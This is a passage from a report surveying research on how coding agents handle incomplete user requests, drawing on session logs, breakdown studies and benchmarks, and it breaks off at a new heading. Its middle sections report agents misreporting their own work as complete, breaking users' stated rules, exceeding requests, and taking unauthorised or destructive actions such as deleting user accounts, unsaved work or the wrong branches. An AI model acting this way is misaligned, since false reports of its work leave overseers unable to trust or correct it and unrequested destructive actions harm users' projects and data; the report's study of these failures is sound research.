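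The model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or the agent. Planning decisions concerned what to do, which approach to take and what counted as done. Execution decisions concerned which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. A typical session had about four exchanges, and the agent took about ten actions per user message.

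On average, users specified most of the task themselves, including the acceptance criteria. But the model can list only decisions that left some trace in the transcript. If the food bank volunteer never mentions phone numbers and the agent puts them on the page without comment, the model may not list this as a decision. Agents therefore probably decide more of the plan than the remaining 30%.

Agents rarely ask the user to make such decisions. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had installed the logging tool Entire and agreed to publish the results. The September 2026 version contains 229,000 prompts from more than 700 public code repositories. In its Claude Code sessions, the agent asked a clarifying question in about 3% of turns. When the user wanted code written or changed, agents asked in 6.8% of turns.

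Users often stepped in just after the agent had finished a plan. The tool call that ends Claude Code's planning stage made up 0.1% of all tool calls, but 14.7% of the last calls before a user interrupted. Stopping at that point is easy because Claude Code is waiting for approval, and it wastes little work because the agent has not yet changed any code. A volunteer who reads "show each volunteer's name and phone number" in a plan can object before the agent builds the page.

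### How Anthropic rated expertise and success

Anthropic's model also rated how much each user seemed to know about the task, on a five-level scale from novice to expert. The rating was based on how precisely the user gave directions, what the user asked the agent to verify, and whether the user tended to correct the agent or the other way around. It applies to the task, not to the person's general ability. A senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language counts as a beginner. An accountant who has never used Python can count as an expert if she tells the agent exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce and notices which case the script mishandles.

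The researchers could not see whether anyone used the software afterwards, so they measured success from the transcript too. The model first judged whether the person had achieved their goal, fully or in part. "Verified success" required a judgment of full success and at least one piece of hard evidence. The evidence could be passing tests, a matching commit (a change saved in version control) or an explicit statement from the user that the result was right.

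Anthropic then compared sessions that matched in kind of work, estimated value, month, subject and broad type of occupation (software-related or not). A session counted as troubled if it contained clear evidence of failure, such as an error, repeated attempts or a frustrated user.

| | Rated novice | Higher ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
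| Verified success in troubled sessions | 4% | 15% (expert) |
| At least partial success in troubled sessions | 60% | 80–81% (intermediate and above) |
| Troubled sessions that failed with no code written | 19% | 5–7% (all other ratings) |

Most of the improvement came between the novice and intermediate levels. Experts did only slightly better than intermediate users, so a working knowledge of the task seems to be enough to get most of the benefit.

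The figures for troubled sessions probably understate the difference between novices and experts. Experts got into trouble less often, and their troubled tasks had about twice the estimated value of novices' troubled tasks. Novices may therefore have been giving up on fairly routine problems while experts were recovering from hard ones.

Experts also got more work out of each message. A typical message in an expert session led to 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with 5 actions and 600 words in a novice session. A user who writes longer or more precise instructions can leave the agent to work for longer, but the agent can then also do more work based on a wrong guess before anyone notices.

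### What the expertise rating measures

Anthropic's conclusion that in its data "success is determined by how well a person understands the problem" is a stronger causal claim than the evidence supports, because the expertise rating partly measures the specification itself. The rating takes into account precise directions and requests for verification, which can improve a session whoever writes them. If the volunteer added that only the shift coordinator may see phone numbers, and asked the agent to confirm this by opening the page without logging in, her rating would probably rise, although she would know no more about websites or the food bank.

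The rating also misses knowledge that a user never expresses. The volunteer may understand the food bank's rules better than anyone, but the model would probably rate her a novice if she typed only "Make a page where volunteers can sign up for shifts".

Part of the link between expertise and verified success may come from how the two are defined. Asking for tests is a sign of expertise, and if those tests pass, they also count as evidence of success. A novice who likes the finished page and closes the window leaves no such evidence. Novices still did worse, by about 14 percentage points, on the looser measure, which depends less on tests and commits. But the same model judged both the user's expertise and the result from the same transcript, so the two judgments may not be independent.

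How a session unfolds can also affect the rating. When the agent makes a visible mistake, the user has a chance to correct it and look knowledgeable, but users look less knowledgeable if the agent has to point out a misunderstanding. Anthropic's adjustments for the type and value of the work don't remove this problem, since it arises within the session.

Thorgeirsson and colleagues avoided these problems by measuring knowledge separately with a computer science test, though they found only moderate correlations. Anthropic's result is still useful evidence about specifications, because sessions in which people give precise directions and ask for checks tend to end better across a far wider range of tasks than any experiment has covered. It remains unclear how much a novice would gain by imitating those habits.

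### Why occupation gives a different picture

Occupation mattered much less than rated expertise. Sessions that produced code reached verified success 34% of the time for people in software-related occupations and 29% of the time for people in other occupations. The rates of at least partial success were 89% and 88%. Each of the ten largest occupational groups came within seven percentage points of software workers. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that a coding background is becoming less relevant to programming with an agent.

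The two comparisons can differ so much because one groups people by occupation and the other by a rating of how they handled one task. A lawyer who builds a script to find missing clauses in contracts works outside software but knows exactly what the script must find. If most people bring tasks from their own field, many people outside software will be rated competent or expert, and the difference between occupations will be small even if task knowledge matters a lot.

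A small difference between occupations also doesn't mean that people who have never programmed do nearly as well as programmers, because many scientists and financial analysts write code at work. Anthropic's model inferred occupation from clues such as file names, documents and vocabulary, and could do so in only about 70% of sessions. The people who worked outside software had also chosen to use a tool made mainly for programmers, and those who tried it once and gave up account for few of the sessions.

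Managers had the highest rate of verified success, slightly above software workers. Their experience delegating may help them direct an agent. But Anthropic points out that managers may simply be more likely to say when they are satisfied, which counts as evidence of success.

This way of verifying success also can't detect a missing constraint. If the volunteer didn't specify that phone numbers should be private, and thanks the agent for a working page that displays everyone's number, the session can still count as a verified success.

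### How often users object

Baumann and colleagues divided users' objections, which they call pushback, into three kinds. In a correction, the user supplies missing information, points out a mistake or changes direction. In a rejection, the user refuses or undoes the work without saying what to do instead. In a failure report, the user says something is broken. One of their examples is "same error, try again", which gives the agent almost as little information as the low-context prompts in the Replit study.

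In the Claude Code sessions, users pushed back in about 46% of turns and interrupted the agent in 4.5%. They did one or both in about half of all turns. The rates stayed fairly stable from January to September 2026, even though the agents improved.

Under this definition, a user who says "actually, let's do X instead" has made a correction even if the agent did exactly what the original request asked, so these figures do not mean that the agent was wrong half the time. The labels are also imprecise. In a test sample, the model's labels matched those of human judges 79% of the time on whether a message was pushback, and 67% of the time on the exact kind.

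Users objected about as often when the agent wrote nearly all the code as when they wrote much of it themselves, so people who leave the writing to an agent evidently still judge what it produces. In 41% of sessions, the agent wrote at least 99% of the code that the user kept. Baumann and colleagues call this vibe coding, although their measure of who wrote the code doesn't show whether anyone read it.

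The rate of pushback varied more by topic, reaching 74% in a group of prompts about the visible parts of applications, such as page layout. People may have strong preferences about appearance. They can also see a misplaced button immediately, whereas they may never notice a wrong rule about who can read a database.

Most of these users were probably unlike the volunteer. Baumann and colleagues call the most common pattern the "expert nitpicker", a user with deep knowledge who keeps the same goal and makes precise technical corrections. "Vague requesters", who leave most decisions to the agent, are probably closer to novices, although experts can also be vague on purpose.

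The logging tool publishes a session only when the user saves work from it, so the collection leaves out failed sessions whose output the user discarded entirely. A model rated the success of the recorded sessions at 73 out of 100 on average. If 20% of all sessions had failed completely and gone unrecorded, the true average would be about 59. Novices' sessions may be especially likely to be missing, since Anthropic found that novices gave up on troubled sessions more often.

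### What goes wrong, and at what cost

Pushback shows that a user objected, but not what the agent had done. Tang and colleagues examined the objections more closely in their 20,574 sessions. They took 14,789 of these from chat histories that developers exported to public repositories and 5,785 from the first release of SWE-chat, so their results partly overlap with those of Baumann and colleagues.

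A language model first extracted possible breakdowns between developer and agent. It often flagged behaviour that the developer had not objected to, or relied on facts not in the log. A second pass therefore discarded nearly half of the candidates, leaving 16,118 episodes. Two experts reviewed 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

An episode could belong to more than one category, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

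| What the agent did | Share of episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Broke a rule the developer had stated | 38% | Expanded a minimal database change into a full migration |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27% | Built endless scrolling instead of numbered pages |
| Misreported its own work | 23% | Confirmed that a feature was complete just before it failed |
| Wrote faulty code | 18% | Added a test that expected the wrong year |
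| Misunderstood the project | 12% | Blamed old settings for errors in the current code |
| Went beyond the request | 10% | Changed a presentation's format after a question about one slide |
| Ran a command incorrectly | 3% | Used syntax that the developer's system did not accept |

The misreported work should worry novices most, because the agent's report may be their only account of anything that doesn't appear on screen. In one session, a developer asked the agent to recheck a feature item by item. The agent replied that all ten items were in place, but the feature failed the next time the developer tried to use it because the database lacked a column. A developer can recognise that error message, and even a novice can see that something has failed. But if the agent had misreported who could read the data, a novice might have seen no sign of the problem.

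Tang and colleagues found that wasted effort or damaged trust was the only visible harm in 90.5% of episodes. In another 8.4%, the agent did easily reversible damage to the project, such as breaking the build. Only 11 of the 16,118 episodes involved damage that was hard to reverse. The exact split is uncertain because the severity labels were the least reliable in the study, matching the experts' judgment only 64% of the time.

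Several of those 11 episodes involved actions that the developer had not authorised, such as publishing a release or deleting unsaved work. In another, a developer wanted people to be able to log in to an application without a password. The agent's change to the cloud configuration replaced the application's store of user accounts, and the developer reported that this had destroyed existing user data. A later change by the agent would have deleted the store again. Tang and colleagues say that once the loss was visible, the agent should have inferred that it had to preserve the accounts, which suggests that the developer had not said so beforehand. The volunteer could lose existing records in a similar way if she asks only for a new way to sign up.

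The low rate of lasting damage also depends on someone noticing the mistakes. Only 9% of episodes in the logs have a clear resolution, partly because people seldom say when a problem has gone away. In 91% of those resolved episodes, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected, and in 3% it corrected itself unprompted. Tang and colleagues argue that developers do the extra work needed before a mistake can spread. A novice who doesn't recognise a mistake can't do this.

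Between February 2025 and April 2026, episodes became rarer relative to the number of messages. A shrinking share of episodes involved faulty code, and a growing share involved broken rules or inaccurate reports. Anthropic also found that the share of sessions devoted to fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% over the seven months it studied. If these trends continue, novices will see fewer crashes and dead buttons, but a larger share of the remaining faults will be ones they can find only by checking whether the agent followed the rules and reported its work accurately.

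Sessions were also more likely to contain an episode when the previous session on the same project had one (52%, compared with 34% otherwise). Differences in difficulty between projects would produce this pattern even if no fault carried over. Still, starting a new conversation doesn't seem to be a reliable way to avoid further problems.

### How often the problem began with the request

An underspecified instruction was a cause in 15% of Tang and colleagues' episodes, and the agent's failure to follow a clear instruction was a cause in 36%. The researchers could not identify a cause in 27%. Excluding those, the share due to underspecified instructions is about 21%. In 11% of all episodes, the agent acted before it had gathered enough information about the project. In 9% it knowingly did more than the user had asked, and in 4% it lost track of something established earlier in the conversation.

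When an agent acts too soon on a vague request, an annotator could reasonably blame either the developer or the agent. The two human experts agreed fully on the cause in only 65% of cases. But even allowing for many mistakes in the labels, agents caused more of these visible breakdowns than the developers' requests did.

Incomplete requests look far more common when they are counted differently. For *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had people annotate a random sample of 100 SWE-chat sessions. They counted an initial request as incomplete if an important requirement about the scope, implementation, checking or delivery of the work appeared only in later messages. By this standard, 56% of first requests were incomplete, though with a sample of this size the true share among such sessions could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 66%.

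The figures of 15% and 56% are compatible because they measure different things. Tang and colleagues started from objections and looked for causes, while Liu and colleagues started from first requests and looked for anything the user added later. A developer who asks for a login page and then adds a password reset has given an incomplete first request, but may have had no reason to object. Developers also often leave requests incomplete on purpose. In an earlier analysis of 11,579 sessions, which Tang and colleagues cite, developers rarely specified a whole task at the start, instead refining it as they went.

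The sampled sessions were also fairly long, averaging 17 user messages. In a long session, people have more chances to think of something new, and more reason to write again if their first request lacked detail.

For the incomplete cases, annotators then set aside messages such as "yes" or "continue" and assessed whether the agent could reasonably have inferred each remaining later requirement before the user stated it. They judged that it could have inferred 52% of these requirements.

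That figure may include requirements an agent could not have known from the start, because the annotators allowed any evidence that had appeared before the user's message, including the results of the agent's own work and errors that had already occurred. For example, an agent might infer that a form must reject empty names only after an empty name has caused an error. The description of the annotation gives no figure for how often the annotators agreed.

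The other 48% had to come from the user. An agent working on the volunteer's project might infer the rule about phone numbers if the existing site already hides them from everyone but the coordinator, but nothing in the files would show that the food bank prefers a waiting list. Liu and colleagues then build a benchmark in which an agent can discover every missing requirement from the project, but many of a novice's requirements exist only in her head or in her organisation's habits.

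### People and needs missing from the logs

All of the public logs come mainly from developers. Researchers have these logs because someone installed a logging tool or exported a chat history, then published the log with the code. A person who builds one website for a food bank is unlikely to do any of this. The September version of SWE-chat contains sessions from 589 users, and about 16% of the sessions come from the repository of the company that makes the logging tool. Anthropic's data include many more kinds of people, but outside researchers cannot read the sessions.

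Needs that users never notice don't appear in any of these datasets, either as objections for Tang and colleagues to classify or as later requirements for Liu and colleagues to count. The gap is probably wider for novices, who notice fewer of the problems that developers would complain about.

Wang and colleagues argue in a position paper that research on coding agents generally lacks data about users. They say that open datasets of ordinary chatbot conversations are a poor substitute, because people working with a coding agent constantly refer to code, error messages and unstated expectations. Standard benchmarks reduce each attempt to a pass or a fail, which discards information about how the person and the agent reached, or failed to reach, an understanding.

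One proposed measure of "task alignment" is G = sim(z_H, z_C), where z_H is the specification the person intends, z_C is the one the agent infers, and sim measures how similar the two are. A log contains the person's words and some signs of what the agent inferred, but not z_H, so someone has to find out what the person intended, for instance by asking them.

Even this measure would miss some of a novice's needs. If the volunteer has a rule about phone numbers but forgets to type it, the rule is still part of z_H, and a researcher could discover the mismatch by interviewing her. But if she has never thought about who can see the numbers, z_H doesn't contain the rule either, and she and the agent could agree completely on a page that exposes everyone's details. A researcher would have to test the software as well as interview its owner to find that kind of gap.

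Wang and colleagues call on companies and researchers to share anonymised records and to collect data through tools that people already use. They also propose simulated users trained on real interactions. They expect research on how people work with agents to keep its value even if agents soon do all the coding. People will still have to specify and evaluate the work, they argue, because many decisions depend on personal taste or on information that only one person or organisation has.

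SWE-chat partly addresses their complaint for open-source developers, but not for novices. The companies that run the agents hold most of the relevant records. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that data on real use sits with "a handful of labs" and says it would be good to make more of it widely available. It describes a pilot in which three outside research groups designed their own studies. Anthropic collected the data and gave them aggregate results to analyse.

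This arrangement could let outsiders ask how often people without programming experience state a constraint, or how often they test anything beyond the ordinary case. But aggregate results from transcripts can't show what those people meant to ask for or whether strangers can read the volunteers' phone numbers a month after the session.

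## Benchmarks that remove information from the request

Logs of real sessions seldom show what the person wanted. Researchers can avoid this problem with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a standard way of scoring them. They take tasks whose correct results they know, delete part of each request or make it vaguer, and keep the files, tools and tests the same. They then run an agent on the complete and incomplete versions. Because they know what they removed, they can tell whether the agent asked about the gap, guessed correctly, guessed wrongly or did more than the user wanted.

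*Ambig-SWE* (2025) is an early example for coding agents. Its tasks are bug reports from real software with some details removed. The agent can question a simulated user, a second language model that has the full report. Later benchmarks vary which information is removed, what kind of person the simulated user imitates, and whether it has the answer.

### Guessing which branch to delete

UnderSpecBench, which *Coding Agents Are Guessing* introduced in July 2026, covers the work of keeping software running, such as restarting a service or clearing out old files. It has 69 families of tasks, each based on a documented incident, a known security flaw or a tool's documentation. Each family has 32 versions of the same request, which differ in how clearly they state the action, how precisely they identify its target, and how much damage a mistake could do.

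In one family, the user wants to delete a stale branch, a parallel version of a project's code that nobody needs any more. For example, a project might have three old branches: an abandoned banner design, a colleague's unfinished calendar and a protected copy of last year's release. The user wants to delete only the banner branch. The clearest request names the action, the project and the branch. A vaguer request refers to "the old one", which could be any of the three. Other versions leave the action unclear instead, or set the task in a live project that other people share.

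The agent works in an isolated copy of the project and runs commands without anyone approving them. When it stops, a program compares the project before and after. If only the banner branch is gone, the run is a safe success. If the calendar branch is gone, the outcome is wrong-target, meaning that the agent acted on something other than the intended object. An outcome is over-scope if the action was broader or more destructive than the task required, such as deleting all three branches, or force-deleting even the right branch with a command that skips the usual safety checks. A run can be both wrong-target and over-scope. If the agent changes nothing, a language model labels its last message as a question, a refusal or an attempt that stopped short, such as a plan.

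The researchers tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and a small version of Codex 5.1, both from late 2025, and DeepSeek V4, from 2026. They ran the models in three harnesses, the programs that connect a model to its tools.

| Harness and model | Safe success | Wrong target | Over-scope | Either violation | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 15.8% | 26.0% | 27.9% | 38.3% |
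| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 13.1% | 24.9% | 27.0% | 44.5% |
| OpenCode, Codex 5.1 mini | 25.3% | 20.3% | 31.0% | 32.2% | 10.5% |
| Codex, Codex 5.1 mini | 15.5% | 24.3% | 31.4% | 32.6% | 31.8% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek V4 | 36.8% | 31.8% | 44.4% | 46.3% | 1.7% |

The paper's abstract gives a higher violation rate, 55.8 to 67.8%, but it counts only runs in which the agent acted. Either way, the averages depend on how many vague requests the researchers included, so they don't predict how often an ordinary user would have this trouble. The differences between versions of a request are more informative.

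The description of the target mattered most. When the request identified the target uniquely, 68% of the runs in which an agent acted were safe successes. With the vaguest descriptions this fell to 9%, and the agent acted on the wrong object in 75%. Vague wording about the action did less harm, lowering safe successes from 51% to 29%. An agent can often work out what someone wants done to a clearly named object, but not which of three old branches they mean. Even when the target was unique, agents exceeded the scope in 31% of the runs in which they acted, though some of those requests were vague about the action.

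Agents were almost as likely to act when a mistake could spread to a shared or live system (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%). They asked more questions as the target became vaguer, but the number of questions did not rise steadily as the action became vaguer. Refusals were rare throughout. The researchers suggest that a missing target gives the agent something definite to ask about, since it can list the candidates. A warning that the system is live signals danger without identifying a missing fact the agent could ask for.

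The food bank volunteer could run into the same problem if she asked an agent to delete "the old list" from a project that contains last month's shifts, an archive and the current volunteer records. She can avoid much of the risk by giving the name or date she sees on her screen. An unstated rule about phone numbers is a harder problem, because the agent has no candidates to choose from.

### Websites for four kinds of simulated user

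*InteractWeb-Bench* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on building websites for simulated users with no technical knowledge. The models ranged from GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, to Qwen3.6-Plus, released a year later. The paper rewrote each of 101 complete website descriptions as four different users might write it. One of the complete descriptions was for a children's recycling game with a leaderboard, rewards, cartoon drawings, seashell-coloured containers and crimson game parts.

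| Simulated user | The request for the recycling game | Requirements met, range across nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Rambling | Nearly all the requirements, mixed with talk about weather, lawns and a new café | 30–54% |
| Metaphorical | The colours become "sandy shores" and the warmth of a sunset | 25–38% |
| Contradictory | Containers are invisible but have a seashell background | 24–39% |
| Minimal | "Make a recycling game website." | 16–27% |

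A language model calculated the percentages by operating each finished site in a browser and checking it against the original description, with harder requirements given more weight. Every model tested did best with the rambling user and worst with the minimal one. Irrelevant talk evidently does less harm than missing facts, so a novice need not worry much about writing a tidy request.

The low scores for minimal requests are partly a result of the design, since no agent could guess the colors seashell and crimson. But agents could ask questions, and were instructed to do so when a request was vague. Seven of the nine models asked fewer than 0.2 questions per website on average. GPT-4.1 mini asked the most, at 0.94, yet came seventh overall. It is a weak model for this kind of work, so its low score doesn't show that questions are useless. But its questions, like those of the other models,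 uncovered a hidden requirement less than 40% of the time.

Many models added unrequested elements instead of asking questions. Sites by Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.5 contained such elements in 62% and 64% of tasks, and averaged more than 1,400 lines of code. GPT-4.1 mini averaged about 470 lines and added unrequested elements in 24% of tasks. Wang and colleagues infer that models write more code to make up for missing requirements. One exception is a Gemma model that had the highest rate of additions, 72%, but averaged only 675 lines. The measure also counts anything outside the hidden description as unrequested, including sensible guesses that the user might have welcomed.

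Poor coding lowered the scores too. With the complete description of the recycling game, GPT-4.1 built a version where sorting an item correctly did not change the player's score. With only the short request, it asked for clarification, fixed an error and handed over the site once basic sorting worked, without the leaderboard, rewards or colours. It stopped after one ordinary test, much as the Replit students did.

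### The same gap in different models and harnesses

AM-Bench, from October 2026, tests whether such results depend on the model, the harness or the kind of gap. Huang and colleagues wrote seven versions of each of 48 tasks, one complete and six in which the goal, the context or the constraints were ambiguous or missing. In a file-counting task, for example, the complete version requests an exact line count, the version with an ambiguous goal requests a suitable summary, and the version with a missing goal identifies the file but not what to produce. Five models from 2026 attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs.

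Nobody answered the agents' questions, so an agent that stopped to ask would usually leave the task unfinished. To estimate the effect of an answer, the researchers replaced the result of each run that included a question with the same agent's average result on the complete request. This assumes that the user would have supplied all the missing information.

| Version of the request | Task completed | Rules obeyed | Both | Both, if questions had been answered |
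|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Answers to clarifying questions would have nearly tripled success when the request left out the goal, but they barely helped when it left out the constraints. Agents almost always obeyed rules they had seen, so the tiny gain implies they asked questions in only about one run in twenty. A missing constraint doesn't hold up the work the way a missing goal does, so it doesn't prompt a question. When the request only hinted at a restriction, agents obeyed it 47% of the time, far more often than when the request didn't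 mention it. The volunteer should therefore mention her rule about phone numbers even if she can't phrase it exactly.

GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna were the most successful of the five models with complete instructions, but came fourth and fifth on average across the six incomplete versions, where DeepSeek V4 Flash came first. The estimated answers did not change this order, so stopping to ask was not the only reason the GPT models fell behind.

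The harness affected how often agents asked questions. In one called NullClaw, they asked in 27% of runs with incomplete requests, compared with 9 to 11% in the other three. NullClaw was 2.3 percentage points behind Codex in actual success, but 6.4 points ahead if the estimates are right. No harness suited every model. Moving from OpenClaw to NullClaw raised the success of DeepSeek V4 Pro by 8.6 points and lowered that of GPT-5.6 Sol by 8.1. In UnderSpecBench, too, Codex 5.1 mini asked three times as often in its own harness as in OpenCode, perhaps because its own harness has a tool for asking. A novice who learns from one product that the agent will ask when it needs something may find that the agent in another product doesn't, even if both run the same model.

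### Requirements that the user does not know

In most of these benchmarks, someone has the full specification, whether or not the agent asks for it. Liu and colleagues found that many first requests in real sessions were incomplete, and they built TiGanEval, a benchmark where the simulated user has only part of the specification. It has 64 tasks with five requirements each. The first request covers at most two of the five requirements, and in 39% of the tasks it covers none.

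In one example, an online shop's checkout keeps timing out, and the owner asks for a module that retries the payment. The shop's records show that timed-out payments have usually gone through and only the confirmation is missing, so a simple retry would charge customers twice. The owner doesn't know this, so asking her would not help, but the agent can find it in the records.

If the agent misses a requirement, the simulated owner sees a consequence, such as a double charge, and writes another message. The agent can deliver up to four times. Eight leading models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, met all the requirements in 61 to 83% of tasks when the request stated them explicitly. With the partial request, they met all the requirements in 3 to 28% of tasks on the first delivery, a drop of 53 to 67 percentage points per model. After four deliveries, the share was 23 to 63%.

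Liu and colleagues told agents either to carry out the request literally or to treat it as evidence of what the owner needs. The second instruction raised the share of requirements met on the first delivery by 16 to 34 percentage points. None of the three models tested with an added planning stage solved more tasks, because the agent often stopped investigating early and wrote a plan that covered only part of the job.

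Reporting a consequence often didn't get it fixed. Agents repaired 45% of the reported problems by the next delivery and another 15% by the one after, but not the remaining 40%. Their most common mistake was to repair the reported case but miss the rule behind it, for instance by refunding one order instead of preventing double charges. A novice who reports a fault could therefore add that it must not happen in other cases, and then test a second case.

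TiGanEval matches a novice's situation more closely than the other benchmarks do, because its users have needs they haven't thought of. However, it includes only requirements that an agent can discover from the project.

### Questions that a person can answer

If the missing fact isn't written down anywhere, the agent has to ask for it. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested eleven agents on programming problems with one of three kinds of ambiguity. The request left out the goal, left out a technical premise such as a list's sort order, or used a vague term such as "clean up" in place of a precise one. Most of the agents used models from 2025, including Claude Opus 4.1 and a coding version of GPT-5.

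Li and colleagues also had GPT-4o, a 2024 model, write code from both sets of requests without asking clarifying questions. It solved 89% of the clear problems and 9% of the ambiguous ones. The rate was lowest for vague terms, at 7%. Lucchetti and colleagues found that replacing programming terms rarely mattered, but most of their replacements kept the meaning, whereas a vague term such as "clean up" no longer specifies what to do. The drop is also larger than ordinary vagueness would cause, because reviewers kept only requests that an agent could not solve without making assumptions.

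The main test instructed agents to ask questions, so it measured how well they ask, not how often they would ask unprompted. The GPT-5 version recovered 95% of the missing premises and averaged about 1.5 exchanges for each one it recovered. Qwen2.5-Coder recovered 64% and averaged 2.4. It tended to ask about one detail and identify the next one it needed only after getting a reply.

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) found that asking more questions doesn't necessarily help. They trained a small model, CLARITI, to ask questions before a separate agent starts coding, and tested it on 250 incomplete bug reports. GPT-5 answered the questions using the full reports, and the same coding agent, built on an open model from 2025, did all the repairs.

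| Who asked the questions | Faults repaired | Questions per report |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, with the full report | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI and GPT-5 did about equally well, differing by only three faults. CLARITI needed fewer questions partly because it asked more often about error messages and other visible signs of failure, which appeared to be the most useful information for repairing the fault.

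Only about 37% of either model's questions were answerable, meaning that the full report contained the requested information and the short one did not. The rest were about information that the agent already had or that neither version contained. Answerable questions tended to be about things the user could see or copy, such as the record of a crash, while unanswerable ones were about the program's internal workings, such as the order in which hidden components run.

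Vijayvargiya and colleagues argue that unanswerable questions do harm by cluttering the information the agent receives. When they trained CLARITI without a reward for answerable questions, its repair rate fell to 24.4%, barely better than asking nothing. However, the share of answerable questions fell only from 37% to 34%, which is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

A question helps only if the person asked understands it and knows the answer, and a novice may not. The people who wrote these fault reports were mostly developers, and the study counts a question as answerable if the original report contained the answer. The study gives "Which Python version?" as an example of a good question, but the volunteer may not know that her website uses Python. If she guesses, or tells the agent to choose, the agent may treat her reply as a firm requirement.

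She can answer other questions better than any developer could, but their wording matters as much as their topic. She may not understand if the agent asks whether to filter the phone column on the server. If it asks whether volunteers should see each other's phone numbers, she can say no at once, and she may realise for the first time that she needs a rule. None of these benchmarks scores questions on whether a person without technical knowledge could understand them.

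Agents are also poor at choosing when to ask. According to *CONTRA* (2026), agents that rely on their own judgment often miss necessary questions, while an earlier method that compares several trial programs asks many unnecessary ones. CONTRA writes candidate questions, generates programs for the possible answers, and checks whether those programs behave differently. By this test, the agent should ask what happens when a shift is full, because a page with a waiting list behaves differently from one that turns people away. *Ask or Assume?* (2026) reports that a system of several agents performed nearly as well as agents with complete instructions, and asked more on complex tasks than on simple ones. Both approaches could spare a novice pointless questions, but she may still be unable to answer the rest.

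### Deleted text and real omissions

All these results depend on how the researchers made the requests incomplete. Each family in UnderSpecBench has one clear request written by hand and 31 others produced by swapping phrases. Vijayvargiya and colleagues had GPT-5 remove randomly chosen kinds of information from developers' reports. Huang and colleagues had a model draft the incomplete versions and then reviewed them.

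A novice's specification differs from a complete one with parts removed at random. The volunteer may describe the shifts in great detail and say nothing about who can read the data. Novices also include mistakes, such as the non-programmer's belief that he was building a mobile app. A benchmark can show what an agent does when a particular detail is missing, but not how often novices omit that detail or what else they omit with it.

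Li and colleagues checked whether their requests sounded real. Two experts rated the naturalness of 50 of them alongside questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers ask each other for help, without knowing which were which. The benchmark's requests scored 4.12 out of 5 and the real questions 4.25. This suggests that the wording is plausible for a programmer, but the facts missing from a natural-sounding request may still differ from those a novice would omit.

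### How closely simulated users match people

Simulated users are often better informed and more obliging than people. In *SWE-Clar* (2026), the simulated client answers from the complete requirements, and a supervising agent checks each reply for accuracy before the coding agent sees it. The minimal user in InteractWeb-Bench starts with a five-word request but gives the exact correct value whenever the agent asks. Simulated users are less helpful than people in other ways. InteractWeb-Bench instructs its users not to volunteer anything, whereas a real person asked about colours might also mention the leaderboard they want.

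Two studies comparing simulated users with people confirm that the difference matters, though both used customer-service tasks. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulators gave more information at the start than people did and objected less when something went wrong. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user. Simulations underestimated agents' performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. They were least accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

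For coding agents, the closest check is *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, November 2026), which builds user simulators from 89 recorded sessions. For each session, a model infers what the user wanted, what they would accept and what prompted each request. The simulator can then respond when a new agent departs from the recorded path.

The researchers gave each simulator the real conversation up to a certain point and compared its next message with what the person had written. A language model scored the similarity from 0 to 100. SWE-WhatIf, which draws on a recording of the actual person, averaged 53.2, while a simpler simulator that had only a list of the user's goals and criteria averaged 26.3. When the simulators had to write three replies in a row, the scores fell to 44.9 and 24.8. Even with the recording, SWE-WhatIf reproduced the person's messages only roughly.

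In 78% of its replays, the simpler simulator asked for something before the real user had. This would make an agent look better at handling incomplete requests than it is, because the agent gets the missing information without asking for it. SWE-WhatIf made early requests in 33% of replays, and in 52% it requested extra work that the real user never wanted, such as another round of checks.

Sixteen users of coding agents also judged simulations of themselves. They rated 49% of the replies as sounding like them, 38% as partly like them and 13% as not like them. Some found the simulations too formal, and a few said the simulator kept insisting on a point they would have dropped.

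How much users said at the start also affected which model did best. Kim and colleagues replayed 58 sessions with five models, scoring each on the goals it met and how many messages it needed from the user. GPT-6 Sol ranked first and Claude Opus 5.5 third when the opening request was detailed, and the two swapped places when it was brief. Each group had only about 30 tasks and each model ran once per task, so the order could change in a larger test. Still, the model that ranks first on full specifications may not be the best one for a novice who writes one short sentence.

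The recordings all came from developers who chose to publish them, so the similarity scores don't measure how well anyone can simulate a novice. Kim and colleagues also had to assume that users accepted whatever they didn't object to. If the volunteer had overlooked the public phone numbers in her session, a simulator built from that session would overlook them too.

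## Security audits and incident reports

Someone who inspects the food bank volunteer's finished site can find exposed phone numbers even if the volunteer never notices or mentions them. Security researchers inspect applications this way in audits, looking for weaknesses an attacker could use.

Audits are especially useful for requirements that don't affect how the page looks. These include who may read or change each record, who may delete the data, where the application stores its secret keys for paid services, and whether anyone can restore the data after a mistake.

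### How a missing access check works

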